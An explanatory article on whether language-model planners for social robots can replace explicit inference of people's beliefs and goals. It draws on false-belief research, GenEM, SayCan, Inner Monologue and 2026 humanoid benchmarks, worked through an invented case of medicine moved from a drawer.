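# Language models as next-action planners for social robots, and whether they can replace mental-state inference

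## Two ways for a robot to decide how to respond to a person

Social robots work among people, for example by greeting visitors, tutoring children, fetching things for patients or sharing a kitchen with somebody. When a person does something, the robot must decide what to do in response, if anything. Many researchers have assumed that a good response depends on first working out what the person believes, wants or feels. Since the early 2020s, a growing number of robots have skipped that step. Their software describes the situation to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the robot carries out the action the model returns.

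A language model is a program trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. Software picks one fragment, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Developers usually train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions, but it still produces continuations that training has made probable. After "The visitor holds out her hand, so the robot should", the model will give "shake it" a much higher probability than "recite the alphabet". It learns this from the many descriptions of handshakes in its training text, so nobody has to write a rule for it. Many current models take images as well as text. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction in the Age of Large Language Models?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 86 studies, counts these as language models too. This broader definition is useful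 for robots because they often perceive through cameras.

Words alone can't move a robot's arm, so engineers give robots skills, which are ready-made behaviours such as "pick up", "open" or "nod" that other software can call by name. Each skill already includes the motor control it needs, so the remaining decision is which skill to use now, and on what.

In a parcel depot, what a robot should do depends mostly on facts about the parcels. A setting is social when it also depends on people's expectations and knowledge. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* names two things that make people predictable to one another. People treat each other as having mental states (beliefs, goals, intentions, emotions) that guide their choices, and they share social norms, which are expectations about acceptable conduct, such as waiting in a queue. A robot that ignores both can execute every skill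 perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

### The moved medicine

An invented case makes this concrete. A woman leaves her medicine in a kitchen drawer and goes out. While she is away, someone moves it to a cabinet, and the robot watches this happen. The woman comes back and opens the drawer. The robot could now do any of the following:

- help with the drawer, say by pulling it out further or holding it open;
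- fetch the medicine from the cabinet and hand it to her;
- tell her that someone moved it to the cabinet.

Helping with the drawer fits the movement the robot can see, but it is useless if she has come for her medicine. Fetching the medicine helps only if she wants it. Telling her where it is corrects her mistake and lets her decide what to do next.

Now suppose she was standing in the kitchen and watched the medicine go into the cabinet. When she opens the drawer a few minutes later, she presumably remembers where the medicine is and probably wants something else, perhaps a spoon. Helping with the drawer is then the sensible response, and bringing her the medicine would be slightly strange. A photograph taken as she opens the drawer would look the same in both versions. Their histories differ, and that matters here because it changes what she believes.

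### From context to action, with or without a belief in between

The observed context is all the information available to the robot's software: the instruction if there is one, camera images or a description of the scene, and a record of what has happened so far. One way to choose a response is to use a next-action planner, which gives the observed context directly to a language model, and the model returns what the robot should do next. In the kitchen example, the context might be a short account of the move, the woman's absence and her return, and the output might be "tell her the medicine is in the cabinet".

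With explicit mental-state inference, the software first computes a separate, readable estimate of the person's mental state, then chooses an action from that estimate. For instance, it might estimate that the woman very probably believes the medicine is in the drawer and probably wants to take it. One well-developed method, inverse planning, works out which beliefs and goals would make her behaviour reasonable. The two designs differ in whether the software chooses the action from a stated estimate. Either can use a language model, since a programmer can also have the model write down what the woman believes before anything chooses an action.

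Let *c* be the observed context, *m* the estimate of the person's mental state, and *a* the action. A next-action planner computes *a* = π(*c*). Explicit inference computes *m* = *f*(*c*) and then *a* = *g*(*c*, *m*). Substituting gives *a* = *g*(*c*, *f*(*c*)), which is also a function of *c* alone. So some direct mapping from context to action can produce any behaviour that explicit inference can, and nothing in principle rules out a planner that always responds well to the person without estimating their beliefs. This leaves open whether training on text yields such a mapping. Even a perfect direct mapping would contain no *m* for an engineer to inspect when the robot does something odd.

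Neither design is obviously better. In *Socially Cognizant Robotics for a Technology Enhanced Society*, Dana, Andrews and colleagues (2023) argue that people can hardly interpret even an instruction without understanding what the speaker is likely to know. In the kitchen example, if the woman calls "bring me the medicine from the drawer", a robot that takes her literally comes back with nothing. But Dana, Andrews and colleagues also acknowledge that existing models for estimating mental states, which weigh possible goals by probability, work only in very limited contexts with a small set of goals fixed in advance. A household robot would have to choose among hundreds or thousands of things that a person might want. Much of the language model's appeal is that nobody has to list these goals beforehand.

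### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is what psychologists call the capacity to predict or explain behaviour by attributing mental states. The term comes from a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this capacity. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists concluded that they do not and set the question aside for a time, but it led researchers to ask when children acquire the capacity.

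Testing for mental-state inference is hard because people's beliefs are usually true, so an observer can predict what they will do from the facts alone. If nobody had touched the medicine, an observer would predict that she will look in the drawer, whether the prediction was based on where the medicine is or on where she thinks it is. The two predictions differ only when her belief is false. Bloom and German (2000) explain that predicting an action from a false belief would show an understanding that the mental state, rather than the state of the world, causes the action.

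Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built their false-belief task on this idea in 1983. In the best-known version, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. His mother then moves it to a drawer, and the child being tested has to predict where Maxi will look. PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces the paper's abstract, which gives results for children aged three to nine who followed two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place both times, compared with 57% of four- to six-year-olds and 86% of six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, because the four- to six-year-olds had lost track of where the object started in only about 20% of their errors.

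In the next part of the stories, the character wanted either to deceive a rival about the object's location or to tell a friend the truth. Of the children who had already answered correctly, 85% also worked out that he would send the rival to the object's real location and the friend to the wrong one. They were interpreting his intentions in light of his mistaken belief. A robot in the kitchen has a similar task when it must decide why someone is tugging on a drawer.

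A child who understands that beliefs can be false may still give a wrong answer on the task. Bloom and German point out that the task is difficult even for such a child, partly because it requires following what two characters do. Later researchers therefore looked for less demanding tests, one of which closely resembles the case of the moved medicine.

In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009), a man put a toy caterpillar into one of two boxes. A second experimenter moved it to the other box, either in front of him or while he was out of the room. He then went to the original, now empty box, pulled at the locked lid, and sat back looking disappointed. The infants could help him. When he had watched the move, 21 of 25 eighteen-month-olds (84%) went to the box he had been pulling at. When he had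 missed it, 18 of 25 (72%) went to the box with the toy. Among sixteen-month-olds, 80% went to the toy when he had missed the move, but their choices did not differ from chance when he had watched it. The samples exclude many infants who never helped.

Some children instead tried to tell the man where the toy was. In a pilot with two-and-a-half-year-olds, seven of the twelve who knew he had missed the move did this, compared with one of twelve when he had seen it. The researchers excluded one more child from the analysis because she told the man the new location as he walked in. When he pulled at the old box anyway, she opened it for him. Since she had already told him where the toy was, his pulling no longer suggested that he was looking for it there.

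Psychologists dispute whether the infants chose as they did by reasoning about the man's belief. A child might register only that he doesn't know the toy was moved and expect him to return to where he last saw it. Buttelmann and colleagues discuss this alternative for false-belief tests in general and cite several studies that count against it, but critics have still challenged their reading of the helping experiment. Similarly, when a robot brings the medicine at the right moment, nobody can tell from that correct response alone how its software produced it.

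### How the idea reached robotics

Scassellati (2002) introduced theory of mind to robotics as a design programme in *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot*. He treated two accounts of child development, by the psychologists Alan Leslie and Simon Baron-Cohen, as possible blueprints. Baron-Cohen's account attracted him because it divides a vague ability into parts, which lets an engineer start with the most basic. One part detects goals in self-propelled movement, another detects where eyes are pointing, a third establishes that two people are attending to the same thing, and the last represents beliefs, including false ones.

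The work was on the lowest-level skills. In an earlier conference version of the paper, from 2000, Scassellati describes Cog, a humanoid upper torso that could find faces and eyes. A system for telling living things from objects by how they move was still under construction, and he noted that it would mistake a tree swaying in the wind for something alive. The robot did not yet represent what anyone believed.

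Robots that did so followed within the decade. In *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009) describe Leonardo, a furry robot that kept its own beliefs about the objects around it separate from a model of its human partner's beliefs, which it built from what the partner could see. They tested it on tasks adapted from the false-belief task, some of which required it to help a person get what they wanted, and gave people the same tasks for comparison. Leonardo could therefore represent both where an object was and where its partner thought it was, as the kitchen case requires. It was tested in a laboratory, with reflective markers on the people and objects it tracked.

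*The grand challenges of Science Robotics* (2018), a list of ten challenges from the journal of that name, includes social robotics. *10 Biggest Challenges in Robotics* (Crowe, 2018) describes this challenge as social interaction and reports three main difficulties: modelling social dynamics, learning social and moral norms, and building a robotic theory of mind. Theory of mind was therefore part of one challenge, although writers sometimes describe it as one of the ten. It makes sense to list norms separately, because a robot could know exactly what the woman believes and still not know whether it should handle her medicine.

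In *Theory of Whose Mind?*, Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) criticize social robotics for having since come to accept theory of mind as fact without question, although scholars outside the field have found serious shortcomings in it.

### Two things that "replace" can mean

Language models have given roboticists a practical reason to question whether robots need to infer people's mental states. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (Jung, 2026) describes recent achievements in "replacing mental-state inference" with language models that suggest plausible next actions. "Replacing" covers two claims that need different evidence.

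One claim, about what the software contains, is that the robot needs no separate estimate of mental states. It holds if a planner can do well without any component producing an estimate such as "she believes it is in the drawer". It still holds if the planner responds to her belief in effect, telling her about the cabinet if she missed the move and helping her with the drawer if she saw it. It also holds if the planner's internal activity varies with her belief but the system outputs no estimate of that belief, which is called implicit tracking.

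The other, much stronger claim is that the robot's behaviour need not depend on people's mental states at all. In the kitchen story, such a robot would do the same thing whether or not the woman had watched the move. This would not matter in many everyday exchanges. A robot can usually return a wave or step aside in a corridor successfully using only the visible facts, and even in the kitchen, a robot that always mentioned the cabinet would only be a little tiresome when she already knew. The claim fails when the right action for someone who knows would be a bad one for someone who does not.

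A planner that handles both versions of the kitchen correctly is evidence that robots can do without a separate, readable estimate of what a person believes, wants or feels, but not that they can do without sensitivity to those states, because its correct responses depended on them. There are therefore two questions. Can a next-action planner respond competently to people without computing such an estimate? And could it do so even if its responses did not depend on people's mental states at all?

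## How a language model proposes a robot's next action

### Drawing an action or ranking several

Every proposal from a next-action planner rests on a conditional probability, p(*a* | *c*), which is how probable the language model makes the action *a* given the observed context *c*. The model works in fragments of text, so this number builds up piece by piece. If the description of an action consists of the fragments *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, then

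p(*a* | *c*) = p(*w*₁ | *c*) × p(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × p(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

Engineers can use these probabilities to let the model write the description itself. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each fragment is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. They can also supply complete candidates, such as "hold the drawer open", "fetch the medicine" and "tell her it is in the cabinet", compute the probability of each, and have the robot carry out the most probable one.

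A language model assigns probability to a particular wording of an action. "Tell her it is in the cabinet" and "let her know where it went" would serve the same purpose for the woman at the drawer, but they split the probability between them. Long descriptions also tend to score lower than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number that is nearly always below one. Ranking candidates therefore requires wording them carefully or correcting for length. Even then, a high score only means that the words are a likely continuation of the text, and doesn't estimate whether the action will work.

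Many planners have the model write some reasoning, *r*, before the action. Strictly speaking, the probability of the action is then a sum over everything the model might have written first:

p(*a* | *c*) = Σ*ᵣ* p(*r* | *c*) × p(*a* | *c*, *r*)

In practice, the software samples one piece of reasoning, *r*, and then an action based on it, so two runs in the same kitchen can end differently because their reasoning differed. If *r* includes "she still thinks it is in the drawer", the process includes an estimate of her belief, although nobody built a component to produce one.

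### What the model returns

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) defines an action as a command to the robot's control interface, such as a target pose or a navigation move. Planners differ in how close the model's own output comes to such a command. For the woman at the drawer, the main forms might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Form of output | What the model might return | What other software still has to do |
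|---|---|---|
| Scores for a fixed list of skills | "tell location" 0.7, "fetch" 0.2, "hold drawer" 0.1 | Run the skill with the top score |
| A plan in words | "Get her attention, then tell her the medicine is in the cabinet" | Match each step to a skill |
| Code | A short program that turns the head towards her, waits until she looks up, and speaks | Run the program |
| A tool call | "Speak", with the sentence to say | Run that one skill and report the result |
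| Motor commands | The gripper's next position and rotation as it reaches for the cabinet | Drive the joints there |

Scoring a fixed list of skills, as Google's SayCan did in 2022, guarantees that the model never proposes a skill the robot lacks, and it lets an engineer see which skill ranked second. But if nobody wrote a skill for telling people where things are, the planner will choose the best of the wrong responses. A small test on a real two-armed robot suggests how restrictive ready-made behaviours can be. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose among preset motions from their text descriptions, and the robot put an object into a container in 25% of attempts. A conventional control program written by the same model succeeded 60% of the time on the same 20-scene test.

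A plan in words isn't limited to the robot's existing skills. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) gives the example of a robot asked to clean up a spill. The model can work out that the robot must first get a rag and then go to the spill, and it can use general knowledge to rule out a placemat as the rag. But something else has to turn "get a rag" into movement, and the robot may have no skill that matches a given step. Writing the full plan at the start is also a problem when the robot is interacting with people, because it fixes the later steps before anyone has reacted to the first.

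Code and tool calls both let the robot respond to what happens along the way. With tool calls, the model requests one skill, receives the result and chooses again. With code, the model writes a program that can check a result and branch or retry without calling the model again. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 700 simulated tasks, with GPT-6 Astra as the planner and the same underlying skills in both conditions. Tool calling succeeded on 63.1% of the tasks and code on 71.7%. The planner solved 96 tasks only with code and 36 only with tool calls. On the tasks it solved both ways, code needed about half as many calls to the model (8.7 on average, against 17.0) and 65% less input.

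Part of that saving comes from showing the model less. In one of the recorded runs, the program has the robot put down a bowl and requests a camera image only if the task is still unfinished. This is sensible when no one is nearby, but if someone were standing beside the robot, the model would get no image of her reaction after a successful placement. A program can check for a frown or a raised hand only if the model included that step when writing it. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model writes tools that carry out whole motions but regains control between motions.

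Motor commands leave the least work to other software. They usually come from a vision-language-action model, which is a language model that accepts images and has been trained further on recordings of robots at work. Google trained the first of these, RT-2, on 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to Williams. RT-2 took an instruction and a camera image and returned numbers for the gripper's position and rotation. Such a model can produce movements that nobody has packaged as a skill, but it needs a lot of robot data, and an engineer can learn little from its coordinates about why the arm is moving. These models are also brittle. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* reports that on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated two-armed tasks, they and a related type of model keep a median of 12–16% of their success when the objects' layout is randomized. GPT-6 Astra keeps 87%, with no robot-specific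 model between it and the robot.

Until recently, general language models could hardly do this kind of work. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave several models direct control of a simulated arm, and the best model completed 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, beat all 40 policies on a RoboDojo leaderboard from that month, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). Issuing one gripper command at a time, it succeeded 22.48% of the time, compared with 19.34% for the best of those policies. In October, Si and colleagues reached 51.6% by letting the model write code using a small library of geometric functions.

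Named skills may no longer help models this capable with physical tasks. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested several command formats with GPT-6 Astra on 111 RoboDojo episodes in *JustRUA*. Named skills scored 34.6 out of 100 and plain gripper targets scored 38.0, a small gap for a test of that size. Interrupting each motion after about 0.8 seconds so that the model could look again raised the score from 34.7 to 38.0. Frequent looks are also useful for a social robot because people change what they are doing while it moves. Named skills still let anyone reading the log tell what a command such as "nod" was for, an advantage these scores don't measure.

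### From a social situation to a nod

These experiments are all about objects. The best source for a social example worked through from beginning to end is an older paper, *Generative Expressive Robot Behaviors using Large Language Models* (2024). It describes GenEM, a system that Mahadevan, Chien and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. Jung cites GenEM as his example of replacing mental-state inference. The system used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that worked from text alone. The robot could turn and tilt its head, drive around, speak, and show colours and patterns on a strip of lights.

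GenEM starts from a sentence that either names a behaviour ("Nod your head") or describes a situation ("A person walking by waves at you"). It then calls the language model several times, with a different prompt for each job. An example instruction is to acknowledge a person walking by, without speaking.

1. The first call asks how a human would do this. The prompt contains a few worked examples, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It reasons that acknowledging the person is polite, that speech is unavailable, and that a nod or a smile is a universal sign of acknowledgement. Its answer is to make eye contact and then smile or nod.
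2. The second call receives that answer with a description of what the robot can do, and turns it into a procedure for this particular body. The robot has no face to smile with, so the procedure is to point the head at the person and show a light pattern that stands in for a smile or a nod.
3. The third call turns the procedure into code, using functions that already exist for the head, lights, base and voice. The prompt encourages small, reusable functions, so a finished nod can join the library and become part of later behaviours.
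4. The last call is optional and handles complaints. If a user writes "When you first see the person, nod at them", the model works out what has to change. It also classifies the change, which determines whether the system rewrites the procedure and then the code, or only the code.

The system draws the human behaviour *h* from p(*h* | *l*), where *l* is the original sentence, then the robot's procedure *q* from p(*q* | *l*, *h*), and then the code *k* from p(*k* | *l*, *h*, *q*). Each draw depends on the earlier ones, so a poor idea about what a human would do carries through to the robot's movement. The temperature was zero throughout, but GPT-4's output still varied slightly between runs.

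### What viewers made of it

Mahadevan and colleagues tested the results on people who watched video clips online. For the first study, they recruited thirty participants and excluded one who did not finish. Each saw ten behaviours, including nodding, asking to get past, admitting a mistake and following someone. Each behaviour had three versions: one designed by a professional animator, one produced by GenEM, and GenEM's version revised after up to ten rounds of feedback from one person who knew the robot but had no training in designing such behaviour. Participants rated on seven-point scales how confident they were that they understood the behaviour, how hard it was to understand, and how competent the robot seemed.

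With feedback, GenEM did significantly worse than the animator on two of the ten behaviours (shaking the head and following) and significantly better on two others (asking to get past and approaching). A behaviour counted if the difference was significant on any one of the three questions. Without feedback, GenEM again did significantly worse on two behaviours and significantly better on two. Feedback made a significant difference to only one behaviour, the head shake.

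A second study, which recruited twenty-four people and excluded one, tested how well GenEM could imitate the animator's versions. With feedback, GenEM again did worse than the animator on two behaviors and better on two. Without feedback, it did worse on four and better on one.

This was a good result for a system with no training data of its own for these behaviours, but it doesn't show that GenEM matched the animator. Most behaviours showed no significant difference, but when the researchers tested whether any versions were equivalent to within half a point, they found none that were. People also helped to select what the participants saw, whereas a robot in a corridor gets one attempt. In the first study, GenEM generated five versions of each behaviour and six people experienced with the robot ranked them, so the clips without feedback show the best of five. In the second, an experimenter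 picked the closest match out of ten. The participants were also judging a recording rather than a robot that had rolled up and asked them to move.

A separate experiment tested whether the intermediate steps helped. The researchers removed the first two calls, so that the model went straight from the instruction to code, and generated each behaviour five times. The full chain produced 44 working programs out of 50, and the shortened chain produced 34. The shortened chain's five programs for asking to get past a person all failed because none checked how far away the person was.

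An experimenter also read the code for breaches of social norms. On the eight behaviours that both versions could produce at least once, the full chain had four breaches in 40 attempts and the shortened chain had eight in 40. That favours the full chain, but the numbers are small, and three of its five working programs for asking to get past also breached a norm. Because the shortened chain omitted both calls, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from imagining a human and how much from planning for the robot's body.

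The same prompts did worse in some cases on a simulated four-legged robot. All five attempts at approaching a person broke a norm, and in some of them the robot walked to the spot where the person was standing instead of stopping a safe distance away. The researchers suspect that the movement function had no setting for how far away to stop. If so, the robot could have walked into the person even if the model's plan for approaching them was sound.

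### Whether imagining a human response brings in mental states

GenEM's published example of the passer-by gives no evidence that the system depends on mental-state inference. The reasoning contains a norm (acknowledging people is polite), a constraint (no speech) and a convention (a nod counts as acknowledgement), but nothing about what the passer-by believes, wants or feels. Such inference might still have been implicit, because GenEM first prompts the model for what a person would do, and people often act on guesses about what others think and feel. A nod also only makes sense as acknowledgement if the passer-by can understand from it that they have been noticed, but the model can follow the convention without stating this.

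Mental terms are easier to find in descriptions of the robot than of the person it interacts with. After a mistake it can recover from, the four-legged robot turns away, lowers its legs and flashes red to convey regret, then returns to its starting position and flashes green. The robot can display regret to a person without estimating what that person feels.

GenEM doesn't perform explicit mental-state inference, because no step has to output an estimate of the person's state for later steps to use. It could still do so by accident, since the first call's reasoning is passed to the second call, and a remark such as "she looks upset" would probably change the procedure. But the reasoning doesn't have to include such a remark, and might not include it the next time.

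Some interpretation also happens before GenEM starts. Whoever wrote "A person walking by waves at you" had already identified the hand movement as a wave and inferred that the person meant it for the robot, so GPT-4 didn't have to. GenEM is therefore evidence about how well a language model chooses a response once someone has described the situation. It is weaker evidence about whether a robot with only its cameras could tell if the wave was for it or for a friend standing behind it.

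Mental states could also matter indirectly. People often say "excuse me" in a crowded corridor because they suspect that the others haven't noticed them. A model trained on descriptions of corridors can learn the phrase and when people use it without representing what anyone has noticed. It then relies on inferences other people have made, at least in situations common enough to have a settled convention. The case of the moved medicine is harder, because the right response depends on whether this particular woman was in the room when someone moved it. None of GenEM's ten behaviours depends on what a particular person witnessed, and all of them were single responses with no back-and-forth. The user studies support the claim that a language model can turn familiar social situations into gestures that people recognize, but they did not test a case in which two people in the same visible situation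 need different responses because they know different things.

### Planners in late 2026

Current planners perceive the scene directly, whereas GPT-4 in 2024 needed someone to describe it. One current planner has handled something close to the kitchen case. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Stanford and Caltech connected GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. The robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen and records what it sees, which the model uses to build a 3D replica of the room. When a request comes in, the model chooses among skills for walking, picking things up, putting them down and opening drawers. Each skill returns a result, so the model can change course after a failure.

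In one demonstration, a person tells the robot, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?", and asks it to throw out a carton that has gone bad. The model uses its stored views to find the drawer where the medicine is out of sight. The robot then opens the drawer, hands over the medicine and throws out the carton.

This demonstration is technically far beyond GenEM, and beyond what any robot with a fixed list of goals could be expected to do in a new kitchen. The social problem is easier than in the moved-medicine example, because the person says what she wants. The robot has to know where the medicine is, but the right action doesn't depend on where she thinks it is. If somebody had moved the medicine while she was out, the stored views would help the robot tell her only if they also recorded that she wasn't there to see it moved. The demonstration shows that such a request can succeed,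 but not how often.

Speed also matters more with people than with objects. Williams notes that Astra pauses for seconds at a time before its next movement when it controls an arm directly. The pause does little harm when the robot is opening a drawer, but someone who has waved may have walked past by then, so even a good response can come too late. Calling a ready-made skill such as "nod" reduces the number of decisions, but the model still has to make the first one.

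Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, the broadest recent test of language models on a humanoid, on November 25. Models control a simulated G1 with three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice episodes and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It is then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, scoring 71.0 out of 100 with credit for partial progress and fully succeeding in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and fully succeeded in 43.

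The results varied widely by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Together, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

None of the ten tasks requires a response to a person. Besides those already mentioned, the tasks are carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper, watering plants and playing a chess move. The chess task only requires the robot to play an available checkmate in one move, so it doesn't have to work out what an opponent is thinking. RoboDojo groups its tasks into generalization, precision, long sequences, memory and open-ended work, with no category for social tasks. A high score on either benchmark is therefore no evidence that the model would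 respond well to a person, nor does the laundry result suggest that it would respond badly. The scores do help to explain failures elsewhere. If a planner that can reliably walk across a room never goes over to the person who needs help, poor walking is probably not the cause.

Social experiments have no comparable shared measure. Wang and colleagues reviewed language models in human-robot interaction and found that the research is largely exploratory and varies widely in set-up and measures. A 2026 planner is plainly better than GenEM at finding medicine, but it is hard to tell from such studies whether it is socially better, and by how much.

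A planner can also score well on physical benchmarks while making little use of the past. When Berman and colleagues removed most of the earlier interaction from the context in their robot-arm tasks, keeping only the first ten turns and the last six or twelve, only one model did significantly worse. RoboDojo's official software for language models keeps images from only the last two observations. *JustRUA* raised the score from 29.7 to 34.7 with a new control program that keeps all the images, but the official version could still complete many tasks. A planner with images from only two observations could not respond correctly to both versions of the moved-medicine example unless the text history recorded whether the woman was there.

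## Tying a proposed action to the scene and checking it

Even a planner with the full history in its context can propose an action that the robot can't or shouldn't perform. A language model's probabilities come from text, and most of that text is about people, who can do things the robot may not be able to do. Engineers therefore add grounding, which ties the words of a proposal to the objects, places and movements available to the robot at that moment. They also add checks that can delay, change or stop an action.

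### Multiplying by the chance of success

When asked how a robot would bring somebody an apple, a language model may answer that it could go to a nearby store and buy one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give this as an example of an answer that makes sense as text but is no use to a kitchen robot. Their system, SayCan, has the model score descriptions of the robot's existing skills, so it can't choose anything else. SayCan then multiplies each score by the estimated chance that the skill will succeed from where the robot is now:

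score(*a*) = p(*a* | *c*) × v(*a*, *s*)

Here p(*a* | *c*) is the language model's probability for the skill's description, *s* is the current situation, and v(*a*, *s*) is the estimated chance that the robot completes the skill. Multiplying the two assumes that a failed skill contributes nothing to the task and that the language model's probability is the chance that a completed skill helps. The robot runs the skill with the highest product, the software adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the option with the highest product is "done".

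SayCan's language model received only the instruction and the skills already chosen, with no images, so all the system's information about the room came through the value v. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, supplied this value. The reward was 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing, so the expected reward equaled the probability of success. "Pick up the apple" gets a high value when an apple is in view and a low one when the robot is crossing an empty space.

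Suppose the woman from the kitchen example comes home and asks for her medicine, which someone has moved from the drawer to a cabinet. The cabinet door is stiff, and the robot manages to open it about one time in five. The invented numbers might be:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the medicine | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Open the drawer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
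| Ask her a question | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The robot opens the drawer, which is empty. The 0.9 is reasonable, because the drawer very probably will open. But v estimates only whether the robot will complete the skill, not whether doing so would help. The language model's score is meant to estimate that, and its 0.3 for the drawer is too high. If the model's context recorded that the medicine had moved, this score ought to fall. If it fell below about 0.22, the robot would ask instead, even with the other scores unchanged. A better arm would also help, since fetching would score highest once the robot could manage the cabinet more than 54% of the time.

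The 1.0 for asking is more of a problem for social robots, because it means only that the robot can produce the sentence. Robots nearly always succeed at nodding, greeting and speaking in this sense, so multiplying by v hardly changes how these actions rank, and the ranking depends almost entirely on the language model's score. An engineer could instead define success as, for example, the woman getting what she came for. But v would then have to predict her response, which would make it a human model, meaning a component that predicts what a person will do, judge or feel.

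### What grounding achieved in 2022

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM, an older Google language model, on a one-armed mobile robot. They gave it 101 instructions, ranging from "Let go of the coke can" to requests that took more than ten skills. Three people judged, by majority vote, whether each plan was right and whether the robot had carried out the instruction. Ahn and colleagues report that 84% of the plans were right and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions in a replica of an office kitchen, where it had learned its skills. In the real kitchen, these figures were 81% and 60%.

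Without the success estimates, 67% of the plans in the replica were right. By these figures, grounding halved the failures, from 33% to 16%, although the paper's introduction describes it as nearly doubling performance. The biggest gain was on eleven instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, such as "Put the coke on the counter" when the robot might already have the can. The share of correct plans for these rose from 18% to 64%.

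About 65% of the remaining errors came from the language model and 35% from the success estimates. On long tasks the model often stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Having it write a short explanation before choosing helped with this. With added skills for drawers, the system planned all 21 drawer requests correctly, but the robot carried out only a third of them.

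Some of these requests required a guess about the person. After "I just worked out, can you bring me a drink and a snack", the robot brought water and an apple. Ahn and colleagues say the robot understood that she wanted something healthy to recover with. If so, the guess came from the language model's score, since v held no information about what anyone wanted.

### Looking again after each step

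SayCan's language model received no signal when a skill failed. The software added the skill to the model's text and continued as if it had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by adding reports from the scene to the text as the robot worked. One program reported whether the last skill had succeeded. Another listed the objects present or described progress towards the goal. The model could also generate a question for a person to answer.

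In a simulated test, an arm moved blocks and bowls while the researchers added random errors to its camera images and movements. The planner was InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and it made 50 attempts at each task. These are three of the eight tasks:

| Task | List of objects only | List and success reports | List and description of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the blocks in their matching bowls | 56% | 70% | 82% |
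| Stack all the blocks | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Put all the blocks in one named bowl | 52% | 46% | 56% |

Describing progress helped more than reporting success, probably because an action can succeed and still leave the task further from completion. For example, if the arm places a block correctly and then knocks over the tower, the last report is still "success". The drop in the third row is three attempts out of 50, which is too few to mean much. Huang and colleagues generated the reports with scripted programs inside the simulator, and reports based on a real camera would contain more mistakes.

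With this kind of feedback, the robot at the empty drawer can try again. A report that the drawer is empty makes the cabinet a more likely next step. The woman can also correct the robot by saying that she only wanted a spoon. The robot then behaves well without having estimated her goal, but only after making a mistake. This is acceptable if the mistake is opening a drawer, but less so if it is handing someone the wrong pills.

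Current planners rarely need a separate program to describe the scene, because the language model processes the camera images directly. Toropov had GPT-6 Astra steer a real two-armed robot from camera images, and it succeeded 90% of the time on a test of selecting the right object, against 30% for conventional control software. With preset motions, it had succeeded only 25% of the time, on an easier test. Steering from images cost about $5 per attempt and required adjustments for the model's slowness. Ready-made skills can also report back, as in HomeBody, the system that found the medicine in an unfamiliar kitchen.

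Newer models make better use of what they see. On simple control problems such as balancing a pendulum, Berman and colleagues found that older and newer models did about equally well on their first try, and that most of the improvement came in later attempts, after the models had seen the results of earlier ones. In one navigation test, a four-legged robot makes an incomplete turn, and the model has to detect this from the next image and correct it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 on this test. But when invisible walls blocked the route and the model had to find another way round, Opus 4.7 scored 3%, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

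The practice episodes in the humanoid benchmark from Artificial Analysis allow something similar over a longer period. A model can try a movement, see that it fails, and write a note to use in the test. The note partly replaces SayCan's v, without a separately trained estimator.

A language model can also do v's job directly, by judging whether a movement that another system proposes is about to fail. Berman and colleagues tested this by having language models supervise a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into arm movements. Newer language models were better at spotting movements that would fail and less likely to approve every movement. But the supervised system did worse overall than the vision-language-action model on its own, because intervening can also spoil movements that would have worked. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks that the vision-language-action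 model couldn't do alone.

Some developers instead remove the language model before the robot starts. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a test in which a two-armed robot ran programs that developers had prepared with Claude. The robot did eight tasks thirty times each and succeeded in 92.1% of the trials, with no model involved while it worked. Every check on the result therefore had to be in the program already. This approach suits plugging a charger into a socket, where the ways to fail are few and familiar, much better than it suits a conversation.

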